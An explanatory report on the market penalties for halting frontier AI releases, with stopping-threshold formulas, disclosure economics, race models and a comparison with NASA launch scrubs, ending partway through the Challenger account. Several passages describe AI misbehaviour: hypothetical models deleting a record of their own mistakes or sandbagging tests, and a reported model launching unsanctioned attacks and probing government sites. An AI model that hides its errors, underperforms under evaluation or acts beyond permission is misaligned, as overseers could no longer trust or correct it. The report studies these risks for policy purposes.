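# Market penalties for halting an AI release and the incentive to ignore warning signs

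## What is a release halt, and who pays for it?

A release halt is an AI developer's decision to delay, cancel or suspend a model's planned release. Halts matter most at the few companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies sell access to their models and compete on having the best one, so a halt is expensive. It gives rivals time, may send waiting customers elsewhere, and can unsettle investors. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, and the news came one day before its annual developer conference, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

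Halts are hard to judge because developers often find something odd shortly before a promised deadline and cannot tell whether it is serious. If stopping costs enough, a company in that position has a reason to interpret the result favorably, and perhaps a reason not to run the test that would produce it.

### From training to launch

A model starts as a base model, which the developer trains on a very large body of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then prepared updates to ChatGPT. Engineers tuned the base model on examples of good answers, then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote answers, a set of scoring signals rated them, and training made the high-scoring kinds more likely. The candidate then went through automated tests of mathematics, coding and personality. In-house experts also talked to it, in what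 the company called "vibe checks". Safety tests, the ones that could block a launch, mostly checked whether a malicious user could get harmful help. Finally, the company tried the model on a small number of real users before deciding whether to launch it.

Outsiders also test models before release. Before releasing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 external "red teamers", people who try to make a model misbehave, access to unfinished versions for several months, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. By late 2026 some outside testers were working on site at OpenAI, whose *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four such organisations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed his company to giving evaluators continuing access much like an employee's.

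The results go into a safety review. Large developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which test results require which safeguards, or a halt, though a person still has to make the decision. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One shared element is a commitment to stop development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

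OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires automated tests first, with score levels that the company sets beforehand. Staff report the results to a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, which can accept them, ask for deeper testing, or conclude that the model has crossed a danger threshold. If it has, a second report covers the safeguards. The group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides. The board can reverse that decision. But the leadership appoints the group's members and can also decide without them; the group, in the framework's word, cannot "filibuster". The person who decides whether to release the model is therefore also responsible for revenue. That is ordinary in business, and the board's power is a check, but it means that commercial pressure can influence the decision directly.

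Developers often launch a model in stages, first to a small group of users and later to everyone else. The model is also used before its public launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model that can use tools may do damage during research or internal deployment.

### Ways of stopping

The mildest halt is a delay, in which the developer repairs or retests the model and releases it some weeks later. A developer can also suspend a staged launch halfway. Cancellation is harsher because that version is never released, though much of the work may still be usable. Jackson (2026) reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as the cancelled one.

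Unlike these halts, a training pause stops the making of a model rather than its release. Customers may notice nothing for months, because the models already on sale keep running. The financial cost comes later, when the next model is late. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its newest models and wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A month later it paused training again, this time until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes making this kind of checkpoint routine, with structured safety documentation required before any frontier reinforcement learning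 run continues.

In a withdrawal, the developer takes back a model or feature that people already use. This can be quick when the software runs on the company's own servers. After an April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger, OpenAI began a full return to the earlier version three days after finishing the rollout and completed it in about 24 hours. Even a quick withdrawal does not undo what happened while the model was in use. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded.

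A serious finding does not always stop a release. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the company's highest threshold for cyberattack capability, but it released the model with stronger safeguards. Companies also halt products for reasons unrelated to safety. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI closed its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to new subscribers in September 2026 because it was short of computing capacity. Outsiders can find it hard to tell a safety halt from a capacity problem or a publicity move. Jackson expected sceptics to call the GPT-6.1 cancellation a stunt, but did not agree with them.

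### Anomalies

An anomaly is an unexpected test result or behaviour that may or may not show a serious defect. Three invented cases give the flavour:

- Ten days before launch, a model that is supposed to repair a program deletes the file that recorded its own mistakes. It does this once in 2,000 runs. It may have been tidying up.
- A model's score on a test of dangerous biology drops by a third in a week. Perhaps the safety training worked. Perhaps the model is holding back, or somebody changed the format of the answers.
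- An outside tester reports that a model tried to open a website it had no permission to visit. It then turns out that the tester's own instructions contained the address.

Tests sample only some of a model's behaviour, and the behaviour that worries people most is rare. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of missing it, while a product that handles ten million conversations a day would produce about a thousand cases in that time. Seeing the behaviour once in a test still leaves its true rate very uncertain. One case in 1,000 trials is statistically compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 180.

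Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The Preparedness Framework calls one form of this "sandbagging", when a model's performance under evaluation differs from its performance in real conditions, and it treats any single measurement of capability as a lower bound. Recognising a test can also make a bad result harder to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that GPT-6 Astra launched unsanctioned attacks in simulated software projects and often seemed aware of being in a simulation. According to Jackson, the institute's Robert Kirk did not find this awareness reassuring, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had described as real.

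The test itself may also be at fault, with a faulty scoring script or a task that no honest answer can pass. Evidence can conflict even when nothing is broken. Before the 2025 ChatGPT update, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, while the automated tests looked good and the trial users liked it.

More testing usually helps, but it delays the release. When a top-priority alert comes up during training or internal use, OpenAI requires staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Pausing one training job is manageable, but the same rule applied to a product launch could delay it by weeks.

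A false alarm is a halt over an anomaly that turns out to be harmless. A miss is a release that goes ahead even though the anomaly indicated a serious defect. With a given set of tests, a developer can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. The balance depends on its stopping threshold, which is the probability of a serious defect above which it prefers to halt. A bad miss ends up in the news, but a false alarm may never be discovered, because the developer usually changes the model before releasing it and nobody learns what the original would have done.

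### Who charges for a halt, and who for a bad release

Customers can leave a developer that halts a release, and rivals can win them by releasing first. After the GPT-6.1 cancellation, Jackson wrote, users promised on social media to switch to Anthropic's models, though such promises are weak evidence that they cancelled their subscriptions. Amodei warns that commercial incentives feed a "race to the bottom", and wants developers to slow down together so that none of them gives up its commercial position. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also raised the idea of a joint pause, but Siddiqui thought rivals might be slow to agree. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective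 than the other company.

When a company halts a release, investors can sell its shares or decline to buy them. Lenders can ask for higher interest, and suppliers of chips and data centres may expect payment on schedule even if the model meant to run on them is not yet on sale. The press can report the halt as a setback, and staff may leave for a company that is still releasing models. But staff also push companies to be more cautious. Siddiqui lists employee resignations among the events that preceded OpenAI's shift toward caution in September 2026.

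A bad release can also hurt the company. Injured people can sue, regulators can fine the company or restrict its product, and users who lose trust can switch to the same rivals they would have turned to during a halt. Legal duties have grown. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

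These penalties are hard to compare with the cost of a halt, which is immediate and close to certain, because the penalty for a bad release comes later, if at all, and can't exceed what the company is worth. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Once the harm exceeds what the company can pay, other people bear the rest of the loss, and the company doesn't count it when weighing its own costs.

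Both listed and privately held developers can be penalised for a halt. A listed company's share price moves within minutes, which affects the personal wealth of managers who hold shares. A privately held developer has no daily price, but if it spends more than it earns, it must raise more money from investors, and a late model can lower the valuation they offer or lead them to wait. Employees who hold its shares care about that valuation too. A few large backers can also phone the chief executive directly. Some of the pressure also shows up in other companies' share prices. Jackson cited a slide in Asian chip stocks as a sign that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Either kind of company can halt quietly before it has announced a date, so that nobody outside knows there was anything to penalise. The halts on public record are therefore probably the costlier ones.

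For listed companies, researchers measure the reaction with an event study, which compares a share's movement around an announcement with what the market as a whole would predict. They take a stretch of ordinary trading days before the news and estimate how the share normally moves:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here β is the share's sensitivity to the market and α is its average drift. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Suppose β is 1.2, α is zero, and the market falls 1 percent on the day a company announces a delay. The expected return is −1.2 percent, so if the share falls 5.2 percent, the abnormal return is −4 percent, a loss of $20 billion for a company worth $500 billion. Researchers add up the abnormal returns for the few days around the news, to catch leaks and slow reactions, and compare the total with the share's usual daily variation.

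The method works only with news that investors did not expect, and they usually learn from a halt both that the product will be late and that something may be wrong with it. Investors might have marked the share down for the defect whenever they learned of it, so part of the 4 percent may not be a penalty for stopping. The evidence has to show whether the penalty for stopping, excluding any markdown for the defect, exceeds the expected penalty for going ahead, which is the cost to the company of a miss multiplied by the chance that the release is a miss and that somebody makes the company pay for it.

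## How does the cost of delay change the point at which a developer stops?

A developer that has just found an anomaly can compare what it expects to lose by releasing with what it expects to lose by halting. The comparison needs five quantities:

- p, the probability that the model has a serious defect, given the anomaly
- L, the total harm the defect would do after release
- s, the share of that harm the developer would bear itself, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers
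- d, the chance that a delay finds and fixes the defect
- D, the cost of the delay

If the developer releases, it expects to lose p·s·L. If it halts, it loses D for certain, and it still faces the harm if the delay fails to turn up the defect, which adds p·(1 − d)·s·L. Halting is the cheaper choice when p·d·s·L is greater than D, so the stopping threshold is

p* = D / (d·s·L)

In a hypothetical case, a delay costs $200 million, the harm would be $10 billion, and the delay has an 80 percent chance of fixing the defect. If all the harm counts, as it would for society as a whole, stopping is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds 200 / (0.8 × 10,000), or 2.5 percent. If the developer bears only a tenth of the harm, its threshold is 25 percent.

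Whether that gap matters depends on the value of p. Suppose that 1 percent of models at this stage have a serious defect, and that the anomaly appears in 50 percent of defective models and 5 percent of sound ones. Of 100,000 such models, 500 of the 1,000 defective ones would show the anomaly, as would 4,950 of the 99,000 sound ones. Of the 5,450 models with the anomaly, 500 would be defective, so p is about 9.2 percent. Halting would be better for society, with an expected cost of $383 million compared with $917 million for releasing. The developer would release, because its own expected cost is $92 million for releasing and $218 million for halting.

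About ten out of eleven halts over this anomaly would be false alarms, but society should still want the developer to halt every time. Each halt would cost the developer $200 million, and its managers would have to defend a record of mostly false alarms to people who never see the harm that the other halts prevented.

If the cost of delay, D, doubles to $400 million, for example because a rival is about to launch, the developer's threshold for halting rises to 50 percent. At $800 million the threshold reaches 100 percent, and the developer would have no financial reason to halt even if it were certain of a defect. If D stays at $200 million but a halt earns the developer $150 million of goodwill, the net cost of delay falls to $50 million and the threshold to 6.25 percent, so the developer would stop.

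The quality of the developer's diagnostic tools matters as much as the money. If a delay had only a 20 percent chance of finding the defect, the developer's threshold would again be 100 percent and society's would be 10 percent, just above p, so both would release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) reach a related result in *AI Safety and Competition* for a firm that can either test for one period or release at once, learn from the market, and withdraw the product if it proves unsafe. If the firm gives both periods equal weight, waiting can be worthwhile only if testing catches at least half of unsafe products. With a weaker test, the firm either releases immediately or never releases.

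The share s also shrinks once the harm exceeds what the company is worth. s·L then stops rising, so the developer's threshold stays constant while society's keeps falling. A company worth $50 billion that bears all harm up to that sum has a threshold of 0.5 percent for both a $50 billion disaster and a $5 trillion one. Society's threshold for the larger disaster is 0.005 percent.

Nobody at a developer has these numbers. A single bad test result is compatible with a wide range of true rates, so a manager who wants to release can often defend an estimate of p below the threshold. The formula is more useful for showing which way a change in D or s shifts the decision than for settling a particular case.

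### Private and social costs of delay

The example uses the same D for the developer and society, which is rarely right. Suppose that $150 million of the $200 million is subscription revenue that moves to a rival with an equally good model. The developer loses that money, but the rival gains it and the customers still have a model, so society is hardly worse off. Society does lose the other $50 million, the cost of idle staff and hardware, plus whatever users lose by waiting or settling for a second choice. If the users' loss is $30 million, society's D is $80 million and its threshold drops to 1 percent.

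The correction can also go the other way, because a developer keeps only part of a useful model's value as profit and users get the rest. Choi and colleagues find that a monopolist decides as society would if the ratio of total harm to its own liability equals the ratio of total benefit to its own profit. In the example, a developer that bore a tenth of the harm and kept a tenth of the benefit would lose $200 million from a delay that cost users another $1.8 billion. Society's D would then be $2 billion and its threshold 25 percent, the same as the developer's. A small s therefore shows that a developer releases too readily only if it is small compared with the share of the benefits that the developer keeps.

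The case with the lost subscriptions is probably more realistic for a frontier developer with close rivals. When one release slips, users lose little because they can switch to a comparable model, but the delay is expensive for the company for the same reason. Competition therefore raises the private cost of a halt while lowering the social cost.

Developers can reply that their customers may leave for a less careful company. If half the harm would happen anyway through a rival's model, a halt prevents only the other half, and society's threshold for stopping doubles from 2.5 to 5 percent. The objection is fair, but in this example the anomaly would still be reason enough to stop. Society would prefer the release only if more than 70 percent of the harm were unavoidable.

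### Why a developer may prefer not to look

The developer could also have skipped the test that produced the anomaly. It would then have relied on the prior of 1 percent and released. Its expected loss would be 1 percent of $1 billion, or $10 million, while society's would be $100 million.

Suppose the test itself is free. If the developer bears a tenth of the harm whatever it finds, the test is useless to it, because it would release even after seeing the anomaly. Now suppose that a documented anomaly triples its share to 30 percent, because courts and regulators are harsher on a company that knew. After an anomaly the developer's threshold is now 8.3 percent, and it halts. With the test, its expected loss has three parts:

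- There is a 5.45 percent chance that the anomaly appears and the developer pays $200 million for a delay, which comes to $10.9 million.
- There is a 0.1 percent chance that the defect is real, the anomaly reveals it, and the delay still fails to fix it. The developer's share is then $3 billion, which adds $3 million.
- There is a 0.5 percent chance that the model is defective and the test shows nothing. The developer's share is $1 billion, which adds $5 million.

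The developer's total expected cost is $18.9 million with the test and $10 million without it. Society's expected cost falls from $100 million to about $71 million, with the same three parts coming to $10.9 million, $10 million and $50 million. The test therefore saves society about $29 million and costs the developer about $9 million.

Once the anomaly is documented, halting is still the developer's best choice, since releasing anyway would bring its total to $20 million. The harsher treatment of companies that knew makes the developer stop if it has run the test, but also gives it a reason not to run the test. A milder version is worse, because if documentation only doubled the share, a developer that ran the test would release anyway and expect to lose $15 million. It would again prefer not to test, and testing would not have helped anybody.

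The incentive not to test comes from the difference between the two shares of the harm. If the developer bore 30 percent of the harm whether or not it had tested, it would expect to lose $30 million without the test and $28.9 million with it, so it would have a small incentive to test.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) studied the same problem in ordinary consumer products in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, the working paper behind their 1985 article. If testing costs nothing, buyers have little reason to believe that a seller who publishes no results never tested, so withholding results loses sales and the seller does better to test and publish. A law that forces sellers to publish whatever they find weakens this pressure, because a seller that publishes nothing can then plausibly say it did not test.

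In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) assumed that acquiring information has a cost. He concluded that sellers who are allowed to withhold what they learn have too strong an incentive to acquire information, and he favoured requiring them to disclose it. In his account, some information has no social value because it is only advance knowledge that helps its owner get a better deal.

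Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, were less sure that disclosure should be compulsory. In their model, firms can pay to learn how much harm a product does, and buyers purchase less when they expect more harm. When silence is legal, firms publish good news and hide bad news. Buyers become suspicious of silent firms, but not fully, because some of those firms don't know the risk. This makes testing more valuable, because a firm can hide a bad result, while a firm that never tests is still under suspicion. Compulsory disclosure removes both effects, so fewer firms test. With a straight-line demand curve, a firm under compulsory disclosure gains only half of what its information is worth to society, so it spends too little on testing. Voluntary disclosure can therefore leave society better off, even though buyers never hear the bad news.

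These economists agree that a duty to publish reduces the incentive to find out. Shavell thought the extra testing under voluntary disclosure was wasteful, but he and Polinsky later showed that it could make up for a shortage. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, a later reply to Shavell's result, gives another reason to doubt that result, because compulsory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome if sellers already know more than buyers before they investigate. This fits AI developers fairly well, since their staff have usually worked with a model for months before the final tests.

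Neither view fully applies to frontier AI. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, the buyers suffer the harm, so their suspicion puts pressure on the firm, but the victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may never have been customers. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that firms can't repair the product after learning about the risk, whereas repair is the main purpose of a safety test. In their analysis, information never has a negative value for the firm, even when the firm must publish it. The $9 million loss in the worked example arises only because the finding itself increases the developer's share of the harm.

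The results depend on the liability rule. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm however careful it was, the disclosure rules make no difference and the firm has an incentive to learn the risk, as in the example with the share fixed at 30 percent. Under negligence, where only a careless firm pays, the earlier problem remains.

Raising the penalty for concealment may not increase disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied a seller who owes damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller disclosed less often as the damages or the chance of getting caught rose.

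A developer can also test and still learn little. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the information they provide, and that a higher certification standard could help. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2025), in *Regulation and Responsible Innovation*, note that investigating harm early takes resources away from the firm's innovation. In some of their cases, it is efficient to leave all the investigating to regulators, even though regulators typically assess a product only once it is on the market.

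### What outsiders learn from a halt

Customers, investors and journalists see that a release has stopped, but usually not what the tests found. Their conclusion depends on the threshold they think the developer uses. If they know that the developer halts over any anomaly like the one in the example, they should put the chance of a serious defect at 9.2 percent. If they assume the ordinary commercial threshold of 25 percent, they will infer that the developer found something worse and put the chance above 25 percent. Outsiders who mistake a cautious developer for an ordinary one will therefore think its product is much worse than it is. A rival that found the same anomaly and released anyway will look the same to them as a company whose tests found no problems.

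This misreading adds to the cost of delay, D. If it adds $100 million, the ordinary developer's threshold for stopping rises from 25 to 37.5 percent. Halts then become rarer, which makes the next one look even worse.

A developer could try to reduce the market penalty for a halt by explaining it. Daughety and Reinganum (2015), in *Communicating quality*, argue that firms convey quality either through a credible direct claim or through an action that influences what buyers believe. An unexplained halt is an ambiguous action. Publishing the test results would be a direct claim, but it would put the anomaly on record, which in the worked example triples the developer's share of any later harm. It may also show attackers where to look. A developer can therefore have good reasons to stay vague about why it stopped, even though this makes the halt more expensive.

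Outsiders can also view a halt favorably if they believe that only careful companies would accept its cost. This could explain the $150 million of goodwill in the example. But if goodwill were worth more than the delay cost, a developer would profit from halting even without an anomaly. Outsiders who realized this would start to suspect publicity stunts, so goodwill probably cannot exceed the cost of delay for long.

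### A race among rivals

The formula takes D as given, but much of D depends on what rivals do while a developer waits. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known account of how rivals push one another toward risk. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins outright. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

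A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choices.

The effect of the number of teams is easiest to see when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, however many rivals it has. But the extra risk matters only if that team wins, which happens with probability 1/n among n equal teams. More rivals therefore strengthen the incentive to cut safety. The equilibrium safety level is μ/(e·n), capped at 1.

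The table gives the probability of disaster when μ is 2, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. At that value, the widest possible gap in capability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
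| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, the risk of disaster is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. For example, when μ, the importance of capability, is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five.

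In a model of an AI race where a disaster leaves every team with nothing, including the one that caused it, a company can still rationally skimp on safety if it fears losing. But each team chooses its safety level once, before the race, so no team discovers an anomaly halfway or reacts to what a rival does. In the model, the winner also takes everything, however small its lead.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, relaxed that last assumption by letting a small lead improve a team's odds without guaranteeing victory. Teams that learn they are close to their rivals still cut corners, but teams that learn they are far apart compete less. The finding that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge therefore holds only when small leads are highly decisive. In noisier races, public knowledge is often safer. Customers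 can and do change AI suppliers, so the noisier version seems the better guide to a product launch, though not necessarily to a race for a technology that ends the contest.

### Later race models

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. They also find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them.

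Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts the pressure in terms of delay. His question is how much one more month must reduce the cumulative hazard, roughly the running total of catastrophe risk, before a developer accepts it. With three racing developers the answer is 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule that binds them all and maximises their joint payoff, it is 0.25. For a racing developer the requirement is

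N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. Ordinary impatience contributes 0.25 points. Another 0.5 arises because each developer counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and the contest for the prize supplies the remaining 7.5. With the prize and κ held fixed, the requirement is 5.0 for two developers and 10.6 for four.

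As Gan says, these figures describe a scenario. He took a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that the developers would choose to put half their computing power into research. The contest term is large partly because he fitted it to explain that choice. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the requirement falls to 1.7 points, still about seven times the figure under a common rule.

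In this scenario, one developer achieves little by slowing down alone. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, whereas it would fall to 6 percent if all three slowed down. The cautious developer gives up most of its chance of the prize for 27 percent of the possible reduction in risk. Gan adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, leaves the incentive to race unchanged because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

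Choi and colleagues study the release decision of two firms with similar products that may be unsafe. Each firm can launch now or test first. A firm that launches alone keeps a larger share of the market later if its product turns out to be safe. This can lead both firms to launch early even when they would earn more in total if both waited. Similar technology makes early launches more likely because a lead is worth most when the rival's product will also prove safe. In some cases, each firm would wait if it trusted the other to wait, but both launch for fear of missing out.

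Competition can also make firms too slow, which the older race models leave out. If two firms' products are likely to share the same flaws, each firm would like the other to launch first and reveal them. When testing is imprecise, both may hold back even though launching both products would serve their joint interest. As the probability of an unsafe product rises, competing firms go from launching too early to holding back too much. When the risk is high enough, firms wait whether they compete or cooperate.

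Rival firms may hold back if they can observe and respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses to let safety knowledge catch up. At intermediate risk, racing and pausing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

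Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a long lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite about information. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use knowledge of a rival only to decide how hard to race, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing and can also respond when a rival pulls ahead. Developers make release decisions every few months, which favors Fudenberg and Koh's view.

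This restraint, however, depends on the risk of a disaster that would ruin both firms. A disaster that did $10 billion of damage to other people but left both firms in business would not give them the same reason to pause.

Studies of races between countries are similarly divided. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence, but a model from RAND, a policy research organization, suggests that states' incentives will keep favoring acceleration.

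All this assumes that developers judge the danger alike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, which creates a "unilateralist's curse" in which the least cautious of them determines the outcome. If five developers each have an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous capability safe and releasing it, the chance that at least one does so is 67 percent. A developer that knows this may decide that halting would prevent little of the harm, since another is likely to release the same capability anyway.

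Laboratory experiments offer a little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one game in which two companies choose in each round between a safe step, worth 1 unit of progress, and an unsafe step, worth 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and the leader takes a prize. Each unsafe step raises the chance that the company loses everything it has earned. An older evolutionary model, in *To regulate or not* (2019), has the same basic trade-off, and a developer that skips precautions more often is more likely to suffer a personal setback.

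*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who had fallen behind in the game were more inclined to choose the unsafe step. Players also responded to their opponent's last move, and their general appetite for risk did not by itself explain the pattern. A setback in this game affects only the player who took the risk, so players who cut corners were risking their own winnings and not harm to others.

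## How do spaceflight and aviation decide to stop, and why do they sometimes go ahead anyway?

Rocket launch teams and airline pilots also have to decide, close to a deadline, whether an odd reading is a reason to stop. Both have rules written long in advance. Launch teams usually follow theirs, but pilots usually break their rule for abandoning a bad landing, even though the penalty for following it is small. The size of the penalty therefore can't fully explain whether people stop.

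### Stopping a countdown

The first chances to stop a launch come weeks before the countdown. The Rogers Commission's 1986 *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes the process for the Space Shuttle, the reusable crewed spacecraft that NASA flew from 1981 to 2011. Contractors first certified in writing that their parts were ready. Managers at three higher levels then held their own reviews, the last about two weeks before launch. Forty-eight hours before lift-off, a management team took over, and it met the day before launch to settle any open problems.

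A rocket may launch only if conditions meet its launch commit criteria, which are limits written before the countdown. For Artemis II, NASA's first crewed Moon mission in more than half a century, the temperature had to be between 41.4°F and 94.5°F (5°C and 35°C). Any rain ruled out a launch, as did lightning within ten miles in the previous 30 minutes, according to Fox Weather's *Understanding Artemis II launch weather criteria*. NASA's *Artemis I Weather Criteria* (2022), written for the earlier uncrewed flight, describes its limits as "broadly conservative". Weather staff had to report any hazard not on the list to the launch director, who would assess it.

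Near the end of the countdown, the launch director or a deputy polls the stations, each of which monitors one part of the rocket or its surroundings and answers "go" or "no go". One "no go" normally pauses the countdown until the team has dealt with the problem, and a controller who sees a reading outside its limit between polls can also call for a hold. The controller only has to show that the reading is outside its limit, not that the rocket would fail, so a junior engineer doesn't have to win an argument against people who want to fly.

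A computer can halt a launch countdown automatically. In early February 2026 the Artemis II team fuelled the rocket and ran a practice countdown, which NASA calls a wet dress rehearsal. The team planned to stop the count about 30 seconds before lift-off. With roughly five minutes left, a hydrogen leak suddenly worsened and the automatic launch sequencer halted the count, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Will Wait Until March for Artemis II*. NASA's *Artemis II Wet Dress Rehearsal* explains that the leak was at a fuelling connection that had given trouble earlier in the countdown.

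NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, promptly announced that the agency would give up its February launch dates and aim for March. He wrote that NASA had fully expected problems after more than three years without launching this rocket, and that it runs such tests to find them before a flight, according to Engadget's *NASA moves Artemis 2 launch to March after hydrogen leak during testing*. The mission's commander, Reid Wiseman, wrote of the crew's "immense pride" at seeing the rocket fully fuelled, collectSPACE (2026) reported. Artemis I also offered a reassuring precedent. Hydrogen leaks cut short two of its rehearsals in 2022 and forced NASA to scrub, or call off, a launch attempt, but the rocket flew on its next try about two months later, according to Astronomy's *Why NASA's Artemis 2 Moon shot will slip to March*.

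How long a scrub delays a launch depends on the date. After another delay, Artemis II had a two-hour launch window every evening from 1 to 6 April and then none until 30 April, according to News4JAX's *Historic Artemis moon mission must blast off during narrow launch window* (2026). With the same rocket and the same reading, a scrub on 1 April would have delayed the launch by a day, and a scrub on 6 April by 24 days. In the formula for the stopping threshold, D, the cost of delay, would have jumped for a reason unrelated to the risk, whereas a limit that NASA fixed months earlier does not change with D.

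### The night before Challenger

On 27 January 1986, NASA scrubbed the launch of the shuttle Challenger because of crosswinds. Managers then spent half an hour polling everyone on whether they could try again the next morning, and nobody raised a concern about the booster rockets. NASA launched within 24 hours, in the coldest conditions of any shuttle flight, although engineers at the booster manufacturer had objected. Challenger exploded 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died (Aerossurance, *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*).

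Each booster came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. Pressure at ignition bent the joint slightly open, and the rubber had to follow the metal within a fraction of a second to keep the hot gas in. Cold rubber is stiffer and follows more slowly. Engineers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had tested this in 1985. At 100°F an O-ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

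The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). The O-rings had been at 53°F on the coldest earlier launch a year before, and engineers afterwards found jet-black soot that had blown past the first seal. On a conference call on the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F.

NASA's side found weaknesses in the case. Soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and when someone asked the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he couldn't.

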